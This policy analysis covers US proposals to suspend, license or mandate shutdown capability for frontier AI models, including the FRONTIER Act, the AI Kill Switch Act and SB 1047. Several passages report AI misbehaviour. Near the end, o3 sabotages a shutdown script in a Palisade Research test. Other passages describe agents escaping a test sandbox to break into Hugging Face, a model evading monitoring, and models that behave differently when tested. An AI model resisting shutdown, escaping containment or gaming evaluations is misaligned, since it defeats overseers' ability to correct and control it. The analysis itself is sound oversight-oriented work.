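The bill would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as one that is present or impending. This power covers training and internal use as well as release, so it goes further than many licensing proposals. It also applies to every frontier developer, including those that don't sell anything. An order could apply only to particular users or uses, or only until the developer adds a safeguard. Such an order would be much like a conditional licence imposed after the model exists.

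The procedure has two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and a decision must follow within another 30 days. At the hearing, the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. The developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington, but it stays in force unless the court suspends it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to prison.

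These safeguards would address many of the complaints about June's controls on Anthropic's models, which came without an explanation or any way to appeal. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, could argue that the export rules still applied.

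The threshold for an order is high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, yet the government can act only on large events. If a developer reported a serious warning sign, such as its model deceiving it to get around monitoring, the department could not issue an order unless it also judged that a catastrophe was present or impending.

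### The other bills in Congress

In September 2026, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court (Stan 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). This account comes from Reuters, whose sources were mostly anonymous, and no text of the bill had been published. The senators had not agreed how strong the blocking power should be, and who would run the safety tests was also in dispute. The bill would be close to licensing if the government had to run tests before every release, but it would resemble the FRONTIER Act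 if the government could intervene only after seeing a problem.

Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework centred on a licensing body, took a narrower approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and those that refused could not deploy their models. The bill requires developers to submit to the tests but doesn't set a standard their models must meet, so Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* slightly overstates the requirement by describing it as pre-market approval. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, based on the programme's results, and that system could include licences. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*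 (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner's, part of a framework he released in July 2026, would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, as Crowell & Moring describe it. In November a bipartisan group of House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline under the same name. A testing law of this kind is a disclosure rule if failing the test leads only to a published report, but a licensing rule if it bars the model from release.

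The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further than licensing. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and the ability to break into secured systems. If either were enough on its own, the ban might cover models already on sale, since developers use them to speed up their own research. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

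### What OpenAI, Anthropic and their critics propose

Anthropic's draft bill uses many of the same mechanisms as the FRONTIER Act. Developers would test their models, publish the results and submit to outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, according to Reuters, which cited Politico.

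The main difference is who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary orders the suspension, and any challenge is heard afterwards, while the model is switched off. Under Anthropic's bill, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge, and the model would stay in use until then. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had evaded its developer's controls. No other federal department or official could suspend a model. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on this scale. A court can act on a risk before it causes harm, but given this record, the government would probably seldom have a strong case.

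Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high threshold, and its experience in June gives it another reason to want a judge involved. The draft is still stricter than current US law, which gives no one a comparable power.

Alongside mandatory national rules, OpenAI wants developers to be required to write safety documents before they continue some frontier training runs. Like a licence, this requirement would apply before harm occurs, but a developer could meet it without anyone's approval. It would become a licence only if somebody outside the company could reject the document.

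The FRONTIER Act would provide most of the pause procedure that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI credits the sponsors with fixing some problems in the June draft, but objects that the bill would displace state law and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, but it would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

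None of the three proposes a licence. They differ mainly on how easily the government should be able to interrupt a developer that is otherwise free to proceed.

### Why a power to stop is not a licence

A licensing requirement and a government power to stop unsafe models can use the same safety limit and still produce opposite results. Suppose the law sets the maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe at 1% a year, and the best available tests put a model's risk somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. Under licensing, the authority must refuse the model because the developer can't show that its risk is below the limit. If the government must instead show that the risk is above the limit before it can stop the model, the model stays on sale.

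The FRONTIER Act puts a lighter burden on the government than Anthropic's bill would. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary needs only "adequate evidence" at the hearing, and a judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard under which courts usually defer to agencies. Under Anthropic's bill, a judge would have to agree before the government could act.

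A stopping power and a licensing law also differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. If an agency only has the staff to examine six of the ten frontier models that developers want to release in a year, the other four go on sale unexamined under a stopping power. Under a licensing law, they stay off the market even if they are harmless. Underfunding the agency therefore weakens a stopping power but makes licensing more restrictive. Licensing also gives developers a reason to lobby for the agency's budget, since they want it to have enough staff to review their applications.

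American law already uses a middle course in other fields, in which companies must give the regulator time to review their plans but can go ahead if it doesn't object. A drug company that wants to begin human trials must notify the FDA and can usually start 30 days later. Companies planning a large merger must also notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days.

| | Power to stop | Notify and wait | Licence |
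|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | Government | Government, before the wait ends | Developer |
| If the regulator does nothing | Release can go ahead at once | Release can go ahead after the wait | Model stays off the market |
| If the regulator lets a deadline pass later | The order lapses and the model can return | The release stands | The licence lapses and the model must be withdrawn |

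The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so the department may learn about the risks at the same time as everyone else. Orders under the act also expire by default. If the hearing takes the full time allowed, the secretary has only about five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. These deadlines protect developers from indefinite suspension, but if the department misses them, a dangerous model would return to use before the department has decided that it is safe.

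A regulator needs good information to use a stopping power well. Under licensing, the applicant has to supply the evidence, but a regulator with a stopping power has to find it. The audits, verifiers and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act are therefore very important, because without them the secretary would learn about dangerous models mostly from the news.

### What the new Congress could pass

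Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and competing bills.

The new majority wants to act on AI, but AP reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which core ideas would be in a final law. Leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and compulsory incident reports. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether federal rules should displace state ones.

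Senators have not decided which committee should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee. Cruz thinks that taking the issue away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, though he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has not taken a position on a joint committee.

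President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and he has repeatedly argued that regulation could slow the United States in its race with China (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Getting past a filibuster, the Senate's usual means of delay, would still take four Republican senators.

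Given these numbers, a federal licensing law is unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or another serious incident shifts Republican votes. A stopping power is more likely to pass, since Republicans helped write both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft.

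## What are the arguments for and against licensing AI developers?

Congress probably won't license AI developers soon, but that only shows where the votes are. The case for licensing rests on four premises:

1. Frontier models could cause some harms that nobody could undo or pay for.
2. Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
3. Developers who must prove safety before they proceed will produce evidence that they would otherwise keep to themselves or never gather.
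4. Regulators can judge that evidence well enough to justify making developers wait.

Supporters seldom spell out the premise about regulators' judgement, and most objections attack it.

Malgieri and Pasquale would make providers justify their systems, mainly because developers know more about them. Some developers have also backed licensing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues recount in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that Sam Altman asked the Senate for it in 2023 and that Microsoft proposed licensing both large models and the data centres that host them. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) supported a milder measure, government screening of frontier models before release.

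In October 2026 a contributor to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argued for licensing AI developers because some of the harm they might cause would be irreparable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its draft prospectus reportedly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for harm afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. The contributor wants Congress to let frontier developers sell shares to the public only if they hold a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation, compensation funds and a power to pause training that no computing contract could override. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, which would make a voluntary pause very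 expensive.

The case for licensing depends most on the premise that some harm is irreparable. Developers' superior knowledge of their models does not favour licensing by itself. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, uses it to argue against licensing. He thinks companies also have commercial reasons to police their models, and that lawsuits will strengthen those reasons. Anthropic, for example, discovered Mythos's hacking abilities in its own tests and restricted access without a government order. His argument is reasonable for harms that a company can pay for, but when the damage is irreparable, a lawsuit comes too late for both the victims and the industry that was supposed to learn from it.

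The same premise limits the argument to models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so it doesn't support licences for most hiring software. Supporters also have to show that the model creates the danger. Guha and colleagues (2023) discuss an exercise at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training and explain how to make them. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia and concluded that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good. Models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion may be out of date, but regulators should still ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do.

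### Can regulators tell which models are safe?

Lyons argues that nobody, including the government, can certify a model as safe. Like Carpenter and Ezell, he considers models harder to test than drugs. Developers still can't eliminate hallucinations (confident false answers) from their own models, so he thinks a government certificate would give people a false sense of security.

Guha and colleagues explain why the tests are hard to design. A good pre-market test imitates real use, as a car crash test imitates common accidents. A general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, and researchers sometimes call such models "taskless". Updates are also a problem, which the FDA has begun to address for medical devices that use AI. It had approved over 500 such devices by October 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the updates it expects to make,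 and the original approval then covers them. Such a plan is much easier to write for a program that reads X-rays than for a frontier model, whose developer may not know what an update will change.

The best reply is that a licence can cover specific dangers without certifying general safety. A regulator can test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, or whether it can break out of a sealed computer system, without anticipating everything customers might do with it. Uncertainty is also a weak argument for releasing a model by default if the worst outcome is irreparable.

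Licensing would also require technical experts, whom governments struggle to hire and keep. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the Trump administration's cuts to agencies have undermined trust in its capacity to oversee AI. A new licensing body might also duplicate the work of agencies that already understand medicine or aviation. Fees from developers could pay for more staff, and Guha and colleagues suggest running regulatory sandboxes first so that officials can learn what to test.

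Without good tests, regulators therefore can't certify that a model is safe overall. Licensing could still work as long as they can test reliably for the few most dangerous capabilities.

### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

A large company can absorb the cost of a licensing application more easily than a start-up can. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $985 million, and a study that found new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. Lyons says that economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked for licensing. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said of utilities that "regulation has often been sought because of the inconvenience of competition".

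The size of the barrier depends on a developer's other costs. In a hypothetical example, a $20 million review adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triples the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting cheaper models would remove much of the barrier for start-ups, but exempting companies with few customers is riskier. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing only "dominant" platforms, judged by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

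Companies might also capture the regulator, so that it serves the industry instead of the public. Research on professional licences gives some grounds for concern. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that states are more likely to license health care occupations where physicians' groups lobby more. Some studies of licensing's effect on quality found diminishing returns as requirements became stricter, but others found that service improved when states began to license previously unregulated health care occupations.

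Supporters can reply that companies can influence any regulator, even one without formal licensing powers. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"*, Londoño (2026) opposes government approval of models because he expects regulatory capture and political favouritism. Yet he considers the improvised controls of summer 2026 worse than formal licensing, since a statute would at least require the government to give public reasons and allow appeals. A licensing law could therefore reduce the secret discretion he criticises.

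Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now proposes a licence, which is some evidence against the theory that licensing favours incumbents. But a large company can dislike a rule and still benefit from it if the rule hurts smaller rivals more.

Changing who needs a licence can address most of the worry about start-ups. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent because it is a risk under any form of licensing. Companies have more to gain from influencing an official who can veto a rival's model than one who can only inspect it.

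### What happens when thresholds go out of date?

More efficient training methods weaken any fixed compute threshold. If the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. Congress could fix this by letting the regulator lower the threshold or use capability tests as well, so to that extent the objection is only to how the law is drafted.

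But a lower threshold would bring in more developers each year, most of them harmless. Guha and colleagues warn that the number of applications could overwhelm the regulator. Eventually a dangerous model could become so cheap to train that no agency could find everyone capable of making one. So for any particular capability, licensing can slow the spread of dangerous models while people build defences, but it can't stop that spread permanently.

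### Is the delay worth it?

People lose the benefits of a safe model while they wait for its approval. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018, the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers suggested that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence.

A simple inequality shows when a review is worth the delay:

q × p × C > m × B

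Here p is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe, C is the cost of that catastrophe, and q is the chance that the review would prevent it. The review lasts m months, and each month of delay costs the public B in lost benefits. Suppose C is $1 trillion, q is 50% and B is $5 billion. A three-month review is then worthwhile only if p is above 3%, and a one-month review only if p is above 1%. The figures are invented, and the calculation understates the case for waiting if no amount of money could make up for the catastrophe. But it does show that the objection to delay is mostly to slow reviews and to reviewing too many models.

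International competition complicates the case for licensing. According to the James Madison Institute, President Trump said his predecessor's rule requiring developers to share test results threatened to slow innovation and cede the lead in AI to China. The institute describes the pre-release review that Trump's own administration was considering in spring 2026 as arguably more intrusive than that rule.

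The Common Dreams contributor replies that countries can solve such problems by agreement, as the nuclear powers did during the Cold War. Inspectors could monitor the few factories that make the most advanced chips, as well as the large data centres. But no such agreement exists, and Trump rejected broader cooperation after his September summit with Xi Jinping, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

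Mark and Scher reply that, even without a treaty, approval regulation could strengthen American competitiveness by keeping valuable technology away from rivals. This would work only if better security preserved more of the American lead than the delays took away. Chinese developers also face checks before launch, although these mostly concern the content of public chatbots' answers. Still, if falling behind a rival is the greater danger, that is a reason against any licensing law that one country adopts alone.

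### Which models would escape?

Guha and colleagues consider AI licensing especially vulnerable to evasion. Software is hard to stop at a border, so governments have concentrated on controlling hardware exports. Companies can still alter their products to fall outside those controls.

A licensing law could cover foreign companies that sell to American customers, and it could forbid American data centres to host unlicensed training runs. But it couldn't stop people from downloading a model whose weights someone had published abroad. A national licence therefore protects against misuse only while the licensed models are more dangerous than the best freely available ones. If foreign open models are six months behind, defenders get about six months to prepare. Whether that justifies the burden of licensing depends on how long the delay is and how defenders use it.

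A government has more control over open models from its own developers, because it can require a licence before they publish the weights. But open models let outside researchers find faults, as open software has done in cybersecurity. A licensing law could preserve some of this benefit by allowing open release below a set level of capability, or by giving researchers supervised access to the more dangerous models.

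Foreign open models weaken the case for any national licence aimed at preventing misuse. They matter less to the case for licences aimed at preventing laboratory accidents, because a model that escapes from an American data centre is dangerous whether or not people can download a similar one from abroad.

### Would a release licence come too late?

Guha and colleagues report three reasons for licensing models before release. A model could be stolen, a risk Smith also raises. A small trial could put a dangerous model into circulation, and a developer might use a model internally without intending to release it widely.

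The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of this objection. A release licence wouldn't have covered it, but a licence required at an earlier stage might not have prevented it, because the regulator might have trusted OpenAI's sandbox, as OpenAI did. To make a difference, the earlier licence would have had to require a second barrier, or an alarm that someone had to act on.

The incident also complicates the case for licensing, because the attack happened during the kind of test for dangerous abilities that regulators would require. A release licence that called for more of these tests without specifying how to run them safely could make such accidents more common.

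Licensing training, testing and internal use as well would address this objection, which applies only to a narrow design. But the regulator would then need to understand a developer's daily research, which would require more experts and could delay more of the work.

### When would a licence restrict speech?

American law places further limits on licensing. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish two types. A classic prior restraint bans a publication outright, and the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. An administrative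 prior restraint requires speakers to get permission first, which courts accept more readily, but only with safeguards.

A licence for a model would be a prior restraint only if releasing the model counted as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other. They doubt that it protects weights, which are instructions to a machine. Text that a person produces with a model is probably that person's speech. Much of this reasoning comes from *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s encryption software case that doesn't bind other courts.

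Others expect broader First Amendment protection. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech, not conduct. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to question whether "words strung together are speech".

Mark and Scher think that, if courts agree, a licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. The government would also have to justify any refusal. This requirement conflicts with a central purpose of licensing, which is to make developers prove that their models are safe. A law could partly reconcile the two by requiring developers to submit full test results with their applications and requiring the regulator to defend any refusal in court. The developer would still have to produce the evidence, but it would win if the evidence was evenly balanced.

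These procedural safeguards may be unnecessary if a rule is content-neutral, meaning it regulates how people communicate, not what they communicate. A requirement that a model be unable to escape its sandbox might qualify. A rule against explaining how to make a bioweapon depends on the content of the answer, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

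Relying on lawsuits instead of licences would still raise First Amendment problems. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free speech group FIRE, describes a case in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of such lawsuits could discourage authors. Licences face greater suspicion under the First Amendment because they can stop speech before anyone hears it.

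### What have courts decided since?

Three rulings from 2026 bear on the argument, though none concerned a licence to release a model. In February, a federal appeals court considered New Jersey's restrictions on computer files for 3D-printed guns. It accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company, Defense Distributed, hadn't shown that its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). A court that took the same approach to AI might require a developer to show that its model's weights are expressive, which would be hard because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

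In March, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The judge reasoned that this information helps the public choose between models, according to the decision as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. xAI has appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta a constitutional clash for training data transparency*. The ruling gives some support to disclosure rules but has little bearing on licensing, since the law doesn't require xAI to get permission before releasing a model.

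In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Trump administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and labeling the company a supply chain risk, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found from officials' own words and actions that they wanted to make an example of the company. A licensing authority that refused a model for similar reasons could expect the same scrutiny, even if it had the legal power to refuse models.

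### What would administrative law require?

An agency needs clear authority from Congress to license frontier models. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency can't use vague language in an old statute to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Court also ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models in general.

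Once Congress has granted that authority, the agency must explain its criteria and apply them consistently, or a court can strike them down as "arbitrary and capricious". Adopting the criteria also takes time. The White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a major rule before the agency publishes a draft, and another 90 before it issues the final version. The public comment period in between usually lasts 30 to 60 days. Together, these stages can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. If the agency wants to collect the same information from ten or more developers, separate paperwork approval can take over 200 days.

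Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from many of these steps. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, and a 2012 government survey found that about a third of rules were issued without advance notice. But public comment helps guard against regulatory capture by letting outsiders see and challenge what companies have asked for. A reasonable compromise would be to require full public comment before the agency sets the main safety standards, but let it update technical tests quickly and take comments afterwards.

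### When is a developer entitled to a hearing?

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking away property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Mark and Scher expect this to cause few problems for licensing. A company that has only applied for a licence probably has no property right in it yet, although it might claim one based on money it has already spent on development.

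A company that already holds a licence has a stronger case. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. An AI developer could similarly argue that a regulator must hold a hearing before suspending its licence. Courts allow the government to act first in an emergency, for example by seizing diseased food, so a regulator could probably suspend a dangerous model immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, but only if it had evidence that the danger was urgent.

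Congress could avoid some of these disputes by making licences temporary, since a company has a weaker claim to an expired licence. It should also consider compensation. Mark and Scher note that a developer barred from releasing a model might argue that the government had taken its investment and owed it payment under the Fifth Amendment. A developer that had spent billions on training would have good reason to make that argument.

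## What can a design mandate require of an advanced AI system?

A design mandate avoids many disputes over hearings and refusals because developers don't have to apply for anything. The hard part is finding features that would make a frontier model safer.

### One aim, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers to be able to stop a deployed model quickly. It could write that aim as a design mandate, a performance standard or a management-based rule. The wording and figures in this table are invented.

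| | Design mandate | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Every server running the model must have a cut-off switch on a network the model can't reach | Within ten minutes of an order, no copy the developer controls may answer a request | The developer must work out how a shutdown could fail, write a plan and rehearse it twice a year |
| What an inspector does | Looks for the switch | Calls a surprise drill and times it | Reads the plan and the rehearsal records |
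| How a company could comply and still fail | A copy is running on a server that nobody listed | The drill came on a quiet day | The night shift has never read the plan |

Real laws often blur these categories. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a 1988 opinion in which the court observed that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights.

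The legal scholar Cary Coglianese classifies rules by whether they require means or ends, and whether they address one cause of a problem or the whole problem. A design mandate requires a particular means of dealing with one cause, while a performance standard sets an end for one cause. A management-based rule requires planning as a means of dealing with the whole problem.

### When each form suits

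Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that the best form of regulation depends on how similar the regulated firms are and how easily the government can measure results. If firms work in much the same way and their technology is stable, a regulator can study a few of them and write a design mandate for all. If results are easy to measure, a performance standard is usually cheaper, because each firm can find its own way to meet it. Management-based rules make most sense when firms differ and results are hard to measure.

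Meat processing is one example. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which seldom detects microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each one and record whether it kept to the limit. The department doesn't approve a plant's plan in advance, but it can inspect the records and take its own samples.

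Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that regulators should make AI developers look for risks continuously, document what they find and keep people in charge of the system. AI systems differ in how they work and what people use them for, and both change quickly, so a fixed rule will often fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, a ban on using race as a variable wouldn't stop a hiring model from learning to discriminate by postcode, and it might stop the developer from checking whether the model does so. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states with compulsory pollution planning, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to write safety plans.

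That evidence is encouraging, but it comes from fields with long-term records of harm. Health agencies track food poisoning, and factories report emissions. Frontier models have no comparable record, although the new incident-reporting laws may produce one. Planning rules can also be weak. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that Coglianese and Lazer describe required factories to write a reduction plan but not to follow it.

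Coglianese and Crum accept some narrower rules. They think a regulator could reasonably require an AI braking system to pass the usual test for brakes, or a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves. So the disagreement between supporters of planning and supporters of mandates is partly about how many such cases exist. Fast shutdown is probably one of them. An inspector can time it, so by Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning it suits a performance standard.

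Performance standards fail in other ways. Coglianese (2017) warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that they work poorly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A frontier model that recognises a test could similarly behave better during it than in use, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

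### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shutdown mandate, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down.

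The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to write the detailed rules and would then update them every year. It would have to consider a graduated response, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

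To comply, engineers would need an up-to-date list of every running copy, including copies on other companies' servers, and a way to stop each one. A sensible design would keep those controls on a system the model can't change, but the bill doesn't require this. Leading developers can already do much of what the bill does require. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company switched them off for every customer. The mandate would therefore matter most for less careful companies and for dangers that a developer would prefer not to act on.

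The bill is weaker on checking that the switch works. Officials must verify that a company has obeyed a shutdown order, but the bill doesn't require a drill beforehand, so the first full test of a switch could be a real emergency. A violation caused by a "technical defect" also doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a faulty log file, but it might also cover a switch that fails in an emergency. CISA could close much of this gap by requiring regular drills in its rules.

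The Homeland Security secretary could order a shutdown or a lesser measure after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include some warning signs, even if they cause no damage, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. The bill goes further here than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk. But the secretary could not act on a credible warning that an incident was about to happen.

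A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but requesting reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would carry out the shutdown itself, without officials getting direct access to its servers. The fines therefore pressure executives to comply, but they wouldn't help if the executives had lost control of the model.

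### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill appeared days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, which began in an internal test. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing", presumably so that developers aren't punished for looking for problems. The exclusion arguably ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define structured testing. The bill also applies to technology that a company makes available to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

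The text on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the attack, which explains the poor fit. The date also weakens the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, raises stronger objections in the article. He doubts that officials could use the power fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and he expects companies to treat the legal requirement as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed it. He seems right about speed, because the agents in a cyberattack can do a lot of damage before a cabinet secretary has consulted two other officials, as the bill requires. A switch that the company's own staff can use immediately is more valuable than the government's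 power to order its use, and only the mandate to build the switch would guarantee that it existed.

### What California tried in 2024

California's legislature had already passed a shutdown mandate in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The bill combined this design mandate with a management-based rule that would have required the developer to write down when it would use the shutdown and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year.

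California's SB 1047 would have applied its shutdown duty even to a laboratory with no customers, whereas the duty in the federal bill applies only once a company is earning a lot of money from its technology. But SB 1047 would not have required developers to shut down copies they no longer controlled, such as downloaded or stolen weights. A duty that covered those copies would in effect have banned the release of open models.

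Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His veto message did not mention the shutdown duty, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not include one.

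### Do off switches work?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let themselves be switched off. It gave several models maths problems on a computer and warned them that a script would shut the machine down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

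The script was a file that o3 could edit, so the result is evidence against any switch that depends on the model's cooperation. The experiment doesn't establish that o3 wanted to survive, since developers reward models for finishing tasks and the script was an obstacle to finishing, but the motive makes little difference to an engineer. The models tested are now old. A useful mandate would specify where the controls must be, and inspectors would test them with a model that was trying to interfere.

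### Human oversight in Europe

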